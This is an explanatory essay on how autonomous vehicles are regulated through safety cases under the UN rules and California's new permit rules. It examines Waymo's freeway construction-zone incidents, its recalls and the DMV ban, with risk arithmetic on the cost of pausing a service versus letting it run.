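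The rules also include fallback requirements, which the drafters amended shortly before the vote, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft*. In such rules, as in the standards, "fallback" means reaching a minimal risk condition, which a car can do without a checker.

Neither summary mentions a requirement for a checker or any other software architecture. Japan's representative, who co-chaired the drafting group, said the rules rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring than on strict tests with pass/fail criteria. It therefore seems that an end-to-end model could be approved if its manufacturer can persuade an assessor.

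A test with a fixed pass mark is easy to apply but also easy to train for, and a learned planner could pass a hundred standard manoeuvres and still fail on another. A safety case can address the weaknesses of a specific design, but the result depends heavily on who assesses it. For example, if a safety case claims that the planner and checker are independent, the assessor would need to notice if both networks were trained from the same teacher.

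Countries that apply Regulation No. 185 generally accept one another's approvals, so a weak assessment in one country can affect roads in many. During the drafting, Switzerland asked whether the rules on authorities' competence would also apply to authorities that receive an approval, and the British representative answered that they would apply only to the authority that grants it. This avoids repeating the same work in every country, but an authority that receives an approval may lack the staff to find a flaw in the safety case behind it. The drafters are preparing a guidance document, which may make assessments more consistent.

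A safety case must also define which harms it counts. An expert from the organisation Sentient Futures proposed including animals in the definition of "other road user". Other experts replied that the draft already described animal behaviour in as much detail as that of pedestrians and cyclists, and some wondered whether cars would have to respond to insects. The group agreed to discuss the proposal further. A checker that enforces a rule protecting "road users" will protect only those the definition includes.

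### California's permit rules

California adopted its own rules on 28 April 2026. A company must now submit a safety case to get a permit from the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV). *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026), a summary by the law firm Covington, contrasts this requirement with the voluntary self-assessments that NHTSA has encouraged for nearly a decade, which tended to be high-level descriptions. The DMV will evaluate the substance of each safety case and may bring in outside experts.

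California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* requires evidence on five subjects, including "artificial intelligence safety". The company must also describe how the car comes to a controlled stop after a dangerous failure, at a safe distance from moving traffic if practicable. Neither this requirement nor the UN's fallback requirement calls for a checker.

The DMV grants a permit if it is satisfied that the system poses no "unreasonable risk" of accident, death or injury. Covington notes that the rules don't define the term. According to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), the developer of an ordinary car has to complete 50,000 test miles with a safety driver and another 50,000 without one. At Waymo's human benchmark of 3.77 injury crashes per million miles, average drivers would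 have about a 69% chance of covering all 100,000 miles without an injury crash. The test miles can expose an obviously bad system, but there are too few of them to support a statistical argument, so the DMV has to rely almost entirely on the safety case.

The rules are less demanding about retraining. A company needs an amended permit, with an updated safety case and typically 25,000 more test miles, before it makes any of seven changes:

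- a different level of automation;
- a new type of road;
- a top speed more than 15 miles per hour higher;
- a new area;
- removing a restriction on driving conditions;
- a new vehicle model;
- different days or hours of operation.

Replacing the planner isn't on the list. A robotaxi company that wants to start service an hour earlier each day must update its safety case and do more testing, while one that merges its prediction and planning stages into a single model may not need an amendment. The DMV can still request information and restrict a permit later. The list covers changes to where and when the car drives, but much of a safety case for an end-to-end model depends on which version of the model is driving.

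Applicants must also report braking events from the previous year of testing. Hard braking is one of the few outward signs that a fallback has intervened without good reason, so these reports could give the DMV a rough idea of how often that happens, if companies also explain each event.

Emergency officials can also send a company an electronic message that closes an area to its cars, and the company must direct its fleet to leave or avoid that area within two minutes. This works like a fallback operated from outside the car, with the advantage that it doesn't depend on the car's cameras detecting the closure. But it only helps if an official sends the message, which may not happen every time road workers close a lane.

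### Waymo on California's freeways

The DMV used its enforcement powers against Waymo within seven months. Waymo began offering freeway rides to the public in November 2025. On 18 May 2026, some of its cars drove into active construction zones, and the company paused freeway service. In June it recalled thousands of cars because they had driven past ramp-closure signs (CBS News, *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*). Freeway rides restarted on 29 July (Holt, 2026, *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again*).

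The problem came back on 5 November (Associated Press, *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*, 2026), when three Waymo cars entered a construction closure on US Route 101. The next day, a Waymo on Interstate 280 in San Francisco tried to pass police officers who were running a traffic break. In a traffic break, a patrol car weaves slowly across every lane with its lights on to hold traffic back from a hazard ahead (Hogan, *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*). The Waymo moved briefly onto the shoulder to get by, and an officer swerved in front of it to slow it down.

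On 11 November, the California DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. The restriction applies to Waymo's deployment and driverless-testing permits, according to *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026). Jonathan Groveman, a DMV spokesman quoted in KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*, said the freeway operations posed "an imminent hazard to public safety" because cars kept entering zones where people were working. He said the incidents had continued after earlier restrictions and corrective actions.

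According to Paoletto's (2026) *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*, Waymo replied that the Route 101 incident involved no injuries or collisions and that it was working with the state to resume service. Waymo also stopped freeway rides in every other market, which Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* lists as Phoenix, Miami and Austin. Rides on ordinary streets continued, as did freeway tests with trained specialists behind the wheel.

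Waymo filed two recalls on 19 November. Rivers (2026) reports in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* that each appears to cover the whole fleet of 4,488 cars.

The first recall concerns closed freeway lanes. In its filing, Waymo reported eight incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November, again with no collisions or injuries. Waymo was still working on a permanent remedy when Rivers wrote on 30 November, and for now it keeps the cars off freeways.

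The second recall concerns intersections where a person directs traffic by hand, and it did follow a collision. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that a Waymo had followed an officer's directions before something temporarily blocked its view of the officer. Waymo had finished updating the software on 6 November.

These incidents would be difficult for a simple checker. A collision test would accept a trajectory into an empty closed lane because there is nothing to hit, and it would also accept creeping past a stopped school bus. A legality test could reject the trajectory into the closed lane, but only if the car recognised the cones or signs as a closure. At the hand-directed intersection, the checker would also need memory. If an officer tells the car to wait and a van then passes between them, the instruction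 still applies, but a checker that tested each moment separately might treat it as gone.

The right fallback is also unclear. A car that detects it is in a closed lane can stop among the workers, drive past them or merge back into fast traffic. The best choice depends on the site, which the car has already misread once.

Waymo called the episodes "largely isolated incidents", which may be fair relative to the distance its cars drive. But eleven closed-lane incidents in 40 days is about two a week, on top of the more than a dozen in the June recall. The lack of collisions is weak evidence that the risk is low. Even if each incursion had a 24% chance of causing a collision, there would be about a 5% chance of seeing none in eleven. The true risk is probably far lower, but eleven incidents are too few to show it.

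Waymo's overall crash record couldn't show whether its cars handled freeway closures safely. The company's comparison with human drivers excludes freeways, and even a good freeway record would average the closures together with many uneventful miles. The DMV acted because a specific behaviour kept recurring after an attempt to fix it. It didn't wait for someone to be hurt, and it didn't restrict Waymo's service on ordinary streets.

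### What Waymo has to prove

The restriction will stay until Waymo demonstrates effective corrective action. Potter reports that the DMV has given no timeline and wants proof that the cars can reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards. Under the state's rules, a company asks the DMV to lift a restriction by submitting data on how it has addressed the deficiencies. The DMV must lift the restriction once it is satisfied, but the rules don't set a numerical threshold for this.

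Crash rates would not help because the closure incidents caused no crashes. Waymo could count incursions instead, but that would be slow. To show with 95% confidence that the rate had fallen from two a week to 0.2, the company would need about 15 weeks without an incursion while driving as many miles as its old driverless service did. Its supervised test cars probably drive far fewer freeway miles than that.

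Sending test cars to closures on purpose would be quicker. If they met 300 varied closures and would have entered none of them, the rule of three would put the failure rate below 1 in 100 for closures of that kind. Waymo could add simulated closures and an explanation of why the earlier cars went in. A modular stack would help most with the explanation. If engineers could show that perception had detected the cones but the planner had not responded to them, they could make a targeted fix and argue that it covers untested closures. With an end-to-end model, they might have to retrain on more closures and rely on the test results.

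The DMV is therefore demanding a small safety case about one hazard, which would probably have to include both a design claim and a measurement. A verified rule against entering closed lanes would support the design claim, but Waymo would still have to measure how often its cars recognise a closure.

### Whether lower average harm is enough

Philip Koopman has long argued that lower total harm isn't enough to make a robotaxi safe. Among other conditions, he and Widen say that a company shouldn't shift risk onto people who were safer before, and that its cars shouldn't drive in ways that would count as negligent in a person. For example, a court wouldn't excuse a driver for running a red light just because he is safer than average.

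The freeway case fits this argument well. A robotaxi mostly benefits its passengers and the road users it avoids hitting, while construction workers bear the danger when it drives into a road closure. They can't choose which cars come past, and they rely on drivers to respect the cones. If a fleet made roads safer overall but road works more dangerous, the workers could reasonably object that they hadn't been consulted.

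The main reply is that delay also leads to deaths. *The Enemy of Good*, a 2017 RAND report by Nidhi Kalra and David Groves, modelled many possible futures and found that allowing self-driving cars once they were slightly safer than human drivers usually saved more lives than waiting until they were nearly perfect. Over several decades, the difference could reach hundreds of thousands of lives. On this view, a regulator who stops a safer-than-human service over incidents that hurt nobody is protecting identifiable workers but allowing more crashes, with additional victims whom nobody will ever identify.

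Rough arithmetic helps compare the two positions. Suppose the pause moves 2 million freeway miles a week from robotaxis to human drivers, who have one death per 80 million miles, and suppose robotaxis would prevent 80% of those deaths. A six-month pause would then result in about 0.5 additional deaths. That estimate is probably too high, because freeways are safer per mile than the national average. At two incursions a week, the pause would also prevent about 50 incursions, so it would save lives on balance if more than about 1 in 100 of them would have killed someone.

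Nobody knows whether the real figure is above or below 1 in 100, and eleven incidents without a collision are too few to tell. Hogan suspects that Waymo's cars avoid objects well enough that little would have happened. But workers inside a closure may step into a lane because they believe no cars are coming.

The argument that delay leads to deaths is much stronger against a ban on the whole service than against a restriction on one type of road. The DMV's rules allow restrictions by road type, area, weather or hours, so the regulator can stop the behaviour that worries it and keep most of the benefit. But even a narrow restriction would do more harm as the fleet grew. If robotaxis drove 100 times as many freeway miles, the same six-month pause would lead to about 50 more deaths, by the same assumptions. Incursions would also increase unless the software improved, so a larger fleet would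 give both the company and the regulator more reason to find such faults before release.
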